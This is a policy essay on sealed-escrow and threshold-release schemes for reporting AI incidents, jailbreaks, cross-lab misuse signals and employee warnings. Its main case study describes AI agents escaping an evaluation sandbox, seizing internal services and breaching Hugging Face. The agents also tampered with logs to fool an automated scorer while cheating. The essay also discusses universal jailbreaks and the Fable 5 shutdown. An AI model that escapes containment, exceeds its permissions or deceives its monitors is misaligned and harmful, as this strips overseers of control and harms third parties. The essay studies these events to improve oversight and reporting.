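On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability, told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company did not know which model had powered the agents.

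Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards reduced. The agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August with a longer technical report, filled in the weeks before:

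| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to agents on the message board |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and starts repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
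| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement |

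After the June alert, the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Whether the deposits would have matched

Suppose both companies had used an escrow with a report threshold of two and the three-part label from the Orion example. Hugging Face could not have filled in the model version, and OpenAI would have entered the name of a research model that no outsider had heard of. The labels would not have matched, so both deposits would have stayed sealed.

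A label that named the victim would have worked better. Hugging Face could have filed under "intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026" by 16 July. OpenAI could not have used that label until 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. So by the time OpenAI knew enough to choose that label, it was already talking to the other depositor.

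The credentials and the server name would have made good labels. A stolen credential is the same string of characters for everyone who holds it, and outsiders cannot find it by trying each option on a list. Callisto let users enter several identifiers for one person. If both companies had similarly filed under every such trace, their reports would have matched exactly. But OpenAI recovered the files only on 20 July, so even this escrow would have opened no sooner than the companies made the connection by talking to each other.

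With a threshold of three, the reports might have stayed sealed. The agents had also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and someone's account on another service. Either owner could have made a third deposit, but there is no sign that they noticed anything before OpenAI started notifying the people affected. A deposit based on OpenAI's notice would not have been independent.

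### What a direct report could do

Hugging Face's report was useful on its own, even though the culprit was unknown. From 16 July, users could replace their tokens and the police could start investigating. Under threshold release, both would have waited at least four more days.

The delay in identifying the agents was more harmful. From 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and on the last day they gained full control of a cluster of research computers. If someone had traced the break-in to OpenAI on 16 July, the company could have stopped them three days earlier. Publication alone was not enough, because OpenAI read the disclosure and responded as a worried customer. A private message might have worked if Hugging Face's investigators already had the server name by then and recognised whose it was.

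Earlier contact with OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face too. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them, so they switched to an open-weight model. After the two companies made contact, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders.

OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the break-in. Its team saw the message board in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before they did. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

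A rule that counted reports and sent any repeated sighting to a senior manager would have applied on 27 June, because the June alert was at least the second sighting of the message board. But somebody must be able to read the first report to see that the second repeats it, and encryption would have made that harder. There is also no evidence that the May team kept quiet out of fear. OpenAI says only that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity without waiting for a second report, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

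### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI published its account voluntarily. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and laws in New York and Illinois define the term in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
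- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Catastrophic here means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

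Nobody was hurt in the breach, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions shortly after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the condition about tests was arguably met, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since the breach had caused limited financial harm, far short of mass casualties.

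The evidence of deception is now stronger. According to Forlini, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that the agents put great effort into tampering with logs of their own actions so that the automated scorer would accept answers they had got by cheating. Fooling a scorer may still not count as subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring", and the question of catastrophic risk remains open.

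California's emergency office had reached its conclusion more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published. One of its deputy directors said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers answer these questions before they report, although officials often need a report to answer them. An escrow would have a similar problem, because a depositor must decide what an event was before labelling it. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or public believes about the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced cyber or biological skill, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt or the model was public.

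They would also let agencies demand details. The present law requires little more than a date and a short description, which would not show how hard it was to escape from OpenAI's test environment or how long the company took to notice. To limit the burden, they suggest that most events could go into periodic reports, and that a company still responding to an incident could send a simple notice first. Governments could also let companies combine reports and remove names.

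California may expand its reporting duties. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach but miss much of the earlier activity on OpenAI's own network, which gave the best warning. In September, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

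### Deadlines that a sealed deposit would miss

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the incident's date, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny.

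New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns this into deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

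A sealed deposit tells none of these authorities anything. Even if an escrow named the right authority as its recipient, a second report would rarely arrive in time. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that reports of the same danger arrive every two months on average:

| Duty | Deadline | Chance of a second report by then |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | 2% |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 5% |
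| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 8% |
| SB 53, other incidents | 15 days | 22% |

For many incidents the true chance is close to zero, because only the developer has the evidence. A dated deposit could even count against the developer by showing that it had discovered the incident and let the deadline pass. The developer could set the deposit to open automatically on the fifteenth day, but it could just as well send the report directly.

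The law also weakens one motive for sealing, companies' worry about trade secrets, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Officials may share the reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets and security. The EU's AI Act has confidentiality rules too, and Arnold and Llerena point out that it lets the Commission share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

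European rules might have covered the breach even though California's did not. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches does not require an injury. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part, copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset.

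### Hiding records from investigators

In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face breach, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported a similar demand in California. A lab facing such demands might see advantages in a record nobody can open.

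A lab that deposited a report could still be subpoenaed for the original and the logs, messages and test results behind it, because a subpoena generally covers any documents a company holds or controls. If the lab deleted these records after making the deposit, it could be prosecuted for destroying evidence. If the escrow let depositors change or withdraw their reports, as Callisto did, the lab would arguably control the deposited copy too.

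The risk is greater when the deposit is the only written account. A lab could tell its staff to record awkward findings only in the escrow and choose a release threshold it expected never to be met. It could then truthfully tell the FTC that it had no such document. Investigators could still question the staff, but they would need to know whom to ask and what to ask about.

Regulators are already struggling to get details, even without an escrow. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported the state's allegation that the company had answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the attorney general. But Mission Local reported that the independent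 investigators, METR and Redwood, had agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A lab that can openly set such limits might also use an escrow's rules as a reason to withhold more.

Investigators could take their demand to the escrow instead. Callisto relied on attorney–client privilege against subpoenas, but privilege does not cover facts, so a lab could not make an incident secret by describing it to a lawyer. A court might be unable to open a deposit split among custodians in several countries, because it could compel only some of them. If a system like Callisto's used a short menu of labels, a court could order the lawyer and the key server's operator to try every label.

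That method would work just as well on a deposit from a frightened employee. Preventing courts from opening the escrow would protect her better but might help her employer hide evidence. The operators could reduce this conflict by accepting a company's deposit only if the company kept the originals and had already made every report the law required, while letting individuals deposit without those conditions.

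### What no duty covers

These duties fall on developers. SB 53 does not require evaluators, outside researchers or victims such as Hugging Face to report what they find, nor does it require developers to report incidents that do not qualify. AISI's Zero Energy result was a finding about what models could do, so there was no incident to report. Most jailbreaks would also be exempt, as would misuse that does less than catastrophic damage and the many cases where agents get out of a test environment without injuring anyone.

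There seem to be many such incidents. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts days after OpenAI did. Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. It also noted that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

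An escrow might have helped if each lab knew about its own breakouts but did not want to be the first to admit one. The labs could have deposited reports under a broad label such as "agent left its test environment". A second lab's deposit would then have opened both reports, so neither lab would have faced the press coverage alone. But Anthropic and Meta may have looked for breakouts only because OpenAI had announced one. In that case, sealing OpenAI's report would have removed the reason for anyone to make a second.

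A regulator could group labs' reports together, as an escrow would, without waiting for several to arrive. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report that combines critical safety incidents and leaves out names. If the legislature lowered the reporting threshold as Arnold and Llerena suggest, that report could also cover breakouts, and officials would read each lab's report as it came in. A lab would have little to fear from reporting first, since the public would see only the total.

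Members of the public, as well as developers, can already report critical safety incidents confidentially through an online portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Two matching reports from the public might therefore get attention that a single one would not, though Cal OES could count them just as well if each arrived unsealed.

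## Jailbreaks and misuse seen by several labs: counting reports or reproducing them

A breakout inside a lab may have only one witness, but an escrow could realistically receive several reports of the same jailbreak or the same criminal gang. Anyone with access to a model can look for jailbreaks, and one gang may use several companies' models. A second report of a jailbreak is rarely the best check on the first, though, because someone can try the jailbreak again.

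### Where a jailbreak report goes now

Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks.

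They describe three failures. First, many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any security-flaw reporting programmes they have. Second, OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements first, which can stop them from ever telling governments or other developers. Third, developers grade the severity of each report themselves, often by rules they don't publish. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

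An escrow would fix little of this. An agreement that covers all of a researcher's findings would also forbid depositing them in escrow, and a company that ignores one researcher's email could ignore a second researcher's too. The number of jailbreaks also makes matches unlikely. Suppose a model has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and five researchers find one each. The chance that at least two of them found the same one is only about 10%. Real researchers would probably find the easier ones more often, which would raise the chance somewhat. If reports were matched by a label as broad as "universal jailbreak, Orion 4.1", all five would be opened, but the developer would then have up to five separate flaws to repair, and it could have started on the first as soon as someone found it.

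Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that accepts single reports. It would grade them by a common standard and tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited period for repairs. The proposal follows the example of CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

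They also praise a newer Anthropic programme for cyber jailbreaks. It accepts reports from anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers tell other developers what they found. Anthropic launched it after a single jailbreak report led the US government to force two of its models offline.

### How one report took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak and that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise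 it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut out everyone.

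Axios also reported that at least five other companies had called senior officials between the evening of 11 June and the morning of 12 June, before the shutdown. It did not report that any of the five had tested Fable, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, counting each caller as a report would satisfy a threshold of two, three or five with a single finding.

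Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's findings. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she confirmed the jailbreak was easy, but argued that it gave defenders help they needed and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model less useful to defenders. Her review may have made matters worse. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

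Anthropic also reran the tests on other models. In the original report, Fable had found several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. The American testing institute CAISI examined Fable's original safeguards and a strengthened version and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

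Officials had maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. The finding also came during a wider dispute. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

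### What a rerun can settle

A second report would have confirmed only that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic did not deny. Waiting for one looks most attractive in cases like this, where a single report led to a product being shut down worldwide for more than two weeks, but the dispute was about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Another finder who got the same answers from Fable could not have settled that without trying other models. Anthropic had already made a first comparison by the evening of the order, and a tester whom both sides trusted might have needed only a few days.

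A rerun is also stronger evidence when the facts themselves are in doubt. Suppose half of all reported jailbreaks are real. A second finder deposits a matching report about 30% of the real ones, and about 5% of the false ones because two people can share a mistake. A tester who tries the jailbreak confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. The chance that a reported jailbreak is real then changes as follows:

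| What happens after the first report | Chance that the jailbreak is real |
|---|---|
| A second report arrives | 86% |
| No second report arrives | 42% |
| The tester confirms it | 98% |
| The tester fails to reproduce it | 9% |

If a reported jailbreak has a 50% chance of being real, the absence of a second report barely lowers that estimate, because most real jailbreaks don't get a second report either. A failed attempt to reproduce the jailbreak is much more informative. Rerunning it also lets the tester record how dangerous the model's answers are.

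Anthropic has drafted a scale for such tests, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with partners that include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

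A tester can assess the first three by running the jailbreak and comparing the results with those from other models. The number of reports helps only with the fourth, because if several people have found a technique separately, criminals can probably find it too.

The first measure also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that could get a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If a report of the jailbreak had been sealed for those years until a match arrived, it would have been opened only after it was no longer important.

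### When a rerun fails

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works one time in 20, a tester who tries it ten times has only a 40% chance of seeing it work. She needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. The finder should therefore report how often the jailbreak failed as well as how often it worked, and a tester who never sees it work should publish the number of attempts.

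A true report can look false if testers try to reproduce it after the developer has patched the flaw. Anthropic's strengthened safeguards for Fable include a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, so a tester who tried the technique on Fable today would almost certainly fail. CAISI could assess the original safeguards because it had tested them as well as the new ones. Developers would need to keep old versions of models and safeguards available to testers, at least until any dispute was over. Patches are an even bigger problem for an escrow, because once a flaw is fixed, later testers can't find it and report it, so an earlier deposit about it may never be opened.

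Testers also need permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that promises not to punish good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Some answers also need a specialist to judge them. For example, a chemist may have to decide whether a model's instructions would produce a weapon, and she should not have to test them in a laboratory.

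Reproducing reports takes more work if a model has many jailbreaks. Trying 100 of them 59 times each on Fable and eight comparison models would take 53,100 attempts. Software can make the attempts, but experts still have to review some of the answers. A coordinator would have to decide what to test first. It could reasonably prioritize jailbreaks that several people report, but it should still test a severe one that only one person has found.

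Finally, both sides have to accept the tester before a dispute begins. Anthropic chose Moussouris after the dispute had begun, and her technical argument did not persuade officials who distrusted her. CAISI was in a better position because it was part of the department that had imposed the controls, although that might make developers suspicious of it in other disputes.

### Warnings too weak to report

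Unlike a jailbreak, suspected misuse may give other labs nothing to reproduce. Suppose a lab notices that a new customer has asked odd questions about bank software and paid from an unfamiliar account. The customer could be a criminal or a security consultant. If three other labs have noticed the same payment account, the suspicion becomes much stronger, but each lab may not want to name a customer to a competitor on so little evidence.

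Some labs already have a way to share stronger evidence. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
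- Threats concern attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share the likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons, through cyberattacks or by acting autonomously.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or detecting attackers. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures for how much they shared. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it. A customer who uses a model for ordinary fraud may not fit any of the three categories.

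The Forum separates this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority that an event has met defined criteria. Near misses, anomalies and other early warnings often don't meet those criteria, and the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits them better. It warns that companies will share less if the law makes them report every concerning signal, or if taking part in an exchange can create a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to obey such laws, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. Arnold and Llerena want governments to receive many of the events that the Forum would leave to voluntary channels. But the Forum's argument is strongest for signals that neither a lab nor a regulator could act on alone.

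### Why counting helps with weak signals

Imagine five labs with the same million harmless customers and the same 100 attackers. Each lab's alarm goes off for 1% of the harmless customers and 30% of the attackers, and the alarms are independent. The number of labs that must flag a customer makes a large difference:

| Labs that must flag the customer | Harmless customers flagged | Attackers flagged | Flagged customers who are attackers |
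|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | about 49,000 | 83 | 0.2% |
| At least 2 | 980 | 47 | 5% |
| At least 3 | 10 | 16 | 62% |

If investigators acted on a single alarm, they would examine about 590 harmless customers for each attacker they found. If they waited for three, most of the people they examined would be attackers, but this check would miss 84 of the 100 attackers. Waiting for three helps less if the labs' alarms make the same mistakes, as they might if all five labs bought the same list of suspicious accounts.

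A single jailbreak report can be convincing by itself, but much of the evidence for misuse comes from the number of reports. Sealing a single misuse report also does less harm than sealing a single jailbreak report, because outsiders would seldom act on it anyway. The lab that filed it can still investigate or suspend its own customer immediately.

### Using STAR to count across labs

STAR could let labs count these alarms without showing each other the rest of their suspicions. The labs would agree to submit exact strings of characters that an attacker is likely to reuse, such as a payment address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Each lab's software would encrypt each string together with a note about what the customer did. If the threshold were three and three labs submitted the same payment address, the operator could decrypt the address and all three notes. An email address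 that only one lab had submitted would stay hidden.

Exact strings avoid much of the trouble that Callisto's method would have with labels for AI dangers, and many are hard to guess. Davidson and colleagues suggest full web addresses and IPv6 internet addresses as examples. Older IPv4 addresses are easier to guess because there are only about 4.3 billion of them. At the speed Davidson and colleagues measured, one processor running STAR's second server could answer queries about all of them in about 41 days. If the server accepted only 10,000 queries a day from each lab, a single lab would need more than a thousand years to try them all.

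Davidson and colleagues add another protection. The second server regularly replaces its secret key, and users send their encrypted values only after it has deleted the old key. The operator can then no longer use that server to test guesses about the messages it receives. But two strings match only if the labs prepared them with the same key. If one lab saw a payment address in March and another saw it in June, a weekly change of key would prevent a match. The labs could solve this by resubmitting everything from the past 90 days each week.

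With only a few registered labs, outsiders could not flood the system with fake users, but a participating lab could still misuse it. If the threshold were two, a lab could submit its own customers' details to find out which of them a rival had flagged. A threshold of three would make this harder. The Forum's limits on how members use shared information would forbid such submissions for commercial purposes, but someone would have to audit the submissions to enforce those limits.

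The operator would also see how many labs had submitted each hidden string, and which labs they were unless an intermediary removed the senders' names. A lab that wanted others to contact it after a match could put its name in the encrypted note.

This method works much less well for near misses inside labs. To count them, the labs would need a short menu of categories, such as "agent left its test environment", and the operator could search that menu as easily as a menu of AI dangers. It would be simpler to publish totals without names, as California plans to do for critical safety incidents.

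### Apple's two thresholds

In August 2021, Apple described a plan to use a threshold of this sort when checking photos uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child-abuse images (Apple, 2021). Its servers could not decrypt any matches until an account had about 30 of them. Human reviewers would then examine low-resolution copies before Apple reported anyone.

The threshold was meant to prevent false accusations. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, the software wrongly matched three. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose a threshold of 30 matches, so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. But those 30 matches would all come from one person's photos, so they would not be independent reports. Davidson and colleagues note that STAR, by contrast, combines shares from many people.

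Another part of Apple's design was closer to threshold release. An image could enter the list only if at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted it. This rule was meant to stop any single organisation or government from adding an image unrelated to child abuse. AI labs could use a similar rule for a shared list of suspected attackers, so that no single company could get a customer banned everywhere.

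Apple also planned for each device to send some fake match records so that its servers could not count the real matches in accounts below the threshold. Labs could similarly add random strings to their submissions to hide how many real warnings they had, but this would not hide that two labs had submitted the same string.

Apple never introduced the system. In a letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, Apple (2023) said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways to attack, and could lead to demands to search for other material, such as evidence of political activity. The first objection is weaker for AI labs, because they already monitor requests for misuse, but the second applies to them directly. A government could press the labs to count customers who had asked about organising a protest, and the encryption would work just as well for that. The labs could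 publish the types of string they accept and let outside auditors check the software, but a law could override both safeguards.

### Attackers who never reach the threshold

Counting reports across labs misses attackers who use only one lab. If 40 of the 100 attackers in the earlier example used only one, a threshold of three would catch none of them and about ten of the other 60. Attackers who knew about the system could open each account with a different email and payment address. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers might leave no records with any lab.

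The rarest signal may also be the most serious. If a customer spends a week asking one lab's model how to make a pathogen more contagious, the report should not stay sealed because no other lab has encountered him. The lab would need to warn the authorities or the Forum's members directly, and use the sealed count only for signals it would otherwise have kept to itself.

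## Employees who fear being the first to warn

Sometimes an employee believes that her lab is hiding a danger it should have reported. For example, a test might have shown that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and managers might have left the result out of the published safety report. Of all the people who discover AI dangers, she most resembles the students for whom Ayres and Unkovic designed their escrow, because she too depends on the people she would accuse.

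### Those who spoke alone and those who signed together

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focused on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet illegal. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked the companies for an anonymous way to reach the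 board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise, which an employee could have used to make a single report.

The next month, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a sign that AI workers had to make their safety concerns fit securities law because they had no law of their own.

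Two later disputes involve people who had already objected at work. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she opposed a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In June, Devin Kim sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him the previous September for pressing for safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. He was about to present to the company's leaders on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment.

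An escrow could not have hidden either of them, because their managers already knew what they thought. The same would be true of many safety staff, whose job is to raise problems. If a matched report about a danger reached the lab's managers, they would first suspect whoever had complained about that danger in meetings.

Boeing is a better example of what an escrow might fix. After the whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more employees went public. Wilson and colleagues write that each had seen safety hazards, but because they did not know about each other, none could show how widespread the problem was. Ed Pierson, a Boeing whistleblower who sits on Psst's board, told Trapp that a collective approach could have saved lives.

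### Which warnings the law protects

No federal statute is written for AI employees, so in the United States they rely mainly on state law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection, because most of the leading labs have their headquarters there. The main laws and proposals compare as follows:

| Law | What an employee can report | To whom | What she must believe |
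|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | A violation of any law or regulation | Government, or inside the company | Reasonable cause to believe it |
| California SB 53 | A danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company | Reasonable cause to believe it |
| New York Labor Law § 740 | Illegal activity, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reasonable belief |
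| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Illegal activity, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal authorities, Congress, or inside the company | Reasonable belief |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public only in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to believe it is true |

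SB 53's whistleblower section sets the same high bar for catastrophic risk as its rules on incident reports, and it covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing such risks. But SB 53 also forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so someone who reports a concealed test result may not have to show that the model itself poses a catastrophic risk.

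Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's standard. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that an AI agent might escape from its test environment and warned the government before the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether present law would have protected her from retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August.

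The federal proposals would stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers, but companies could still write them. Sayidali and colleagues argue that these agreements frighten people even when no court would uphold them. The SEC already penalizes companies for imposing such agreements, in one case by $18 million. The proposals also do not cover unpaid outside testers.

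The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so hiding a dangerous result could be a reportable breach. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that the EU directive requires investigators to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

### A sealed deposit may not count as a report

All these laws protect reports to particular recipients, and a sealed deposit has not reached any of them. This matters if the lab identifies the depositor and fires her before a match arrives. She might still have a case, since some state laws also forbid employers to punish people they only suspect of whistleblowing. California presumes retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, but she may have trouble showing that she had made one.

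Trade-secret law creates a similar problem. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A deposit with Psst's lawyers could qualify, but one split among a university, a charity and a testing institute might not, even though none of them could read it. If the danger involves no suspected violation, the immunity covers neither deposit.

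### Punishments that are hard to prove

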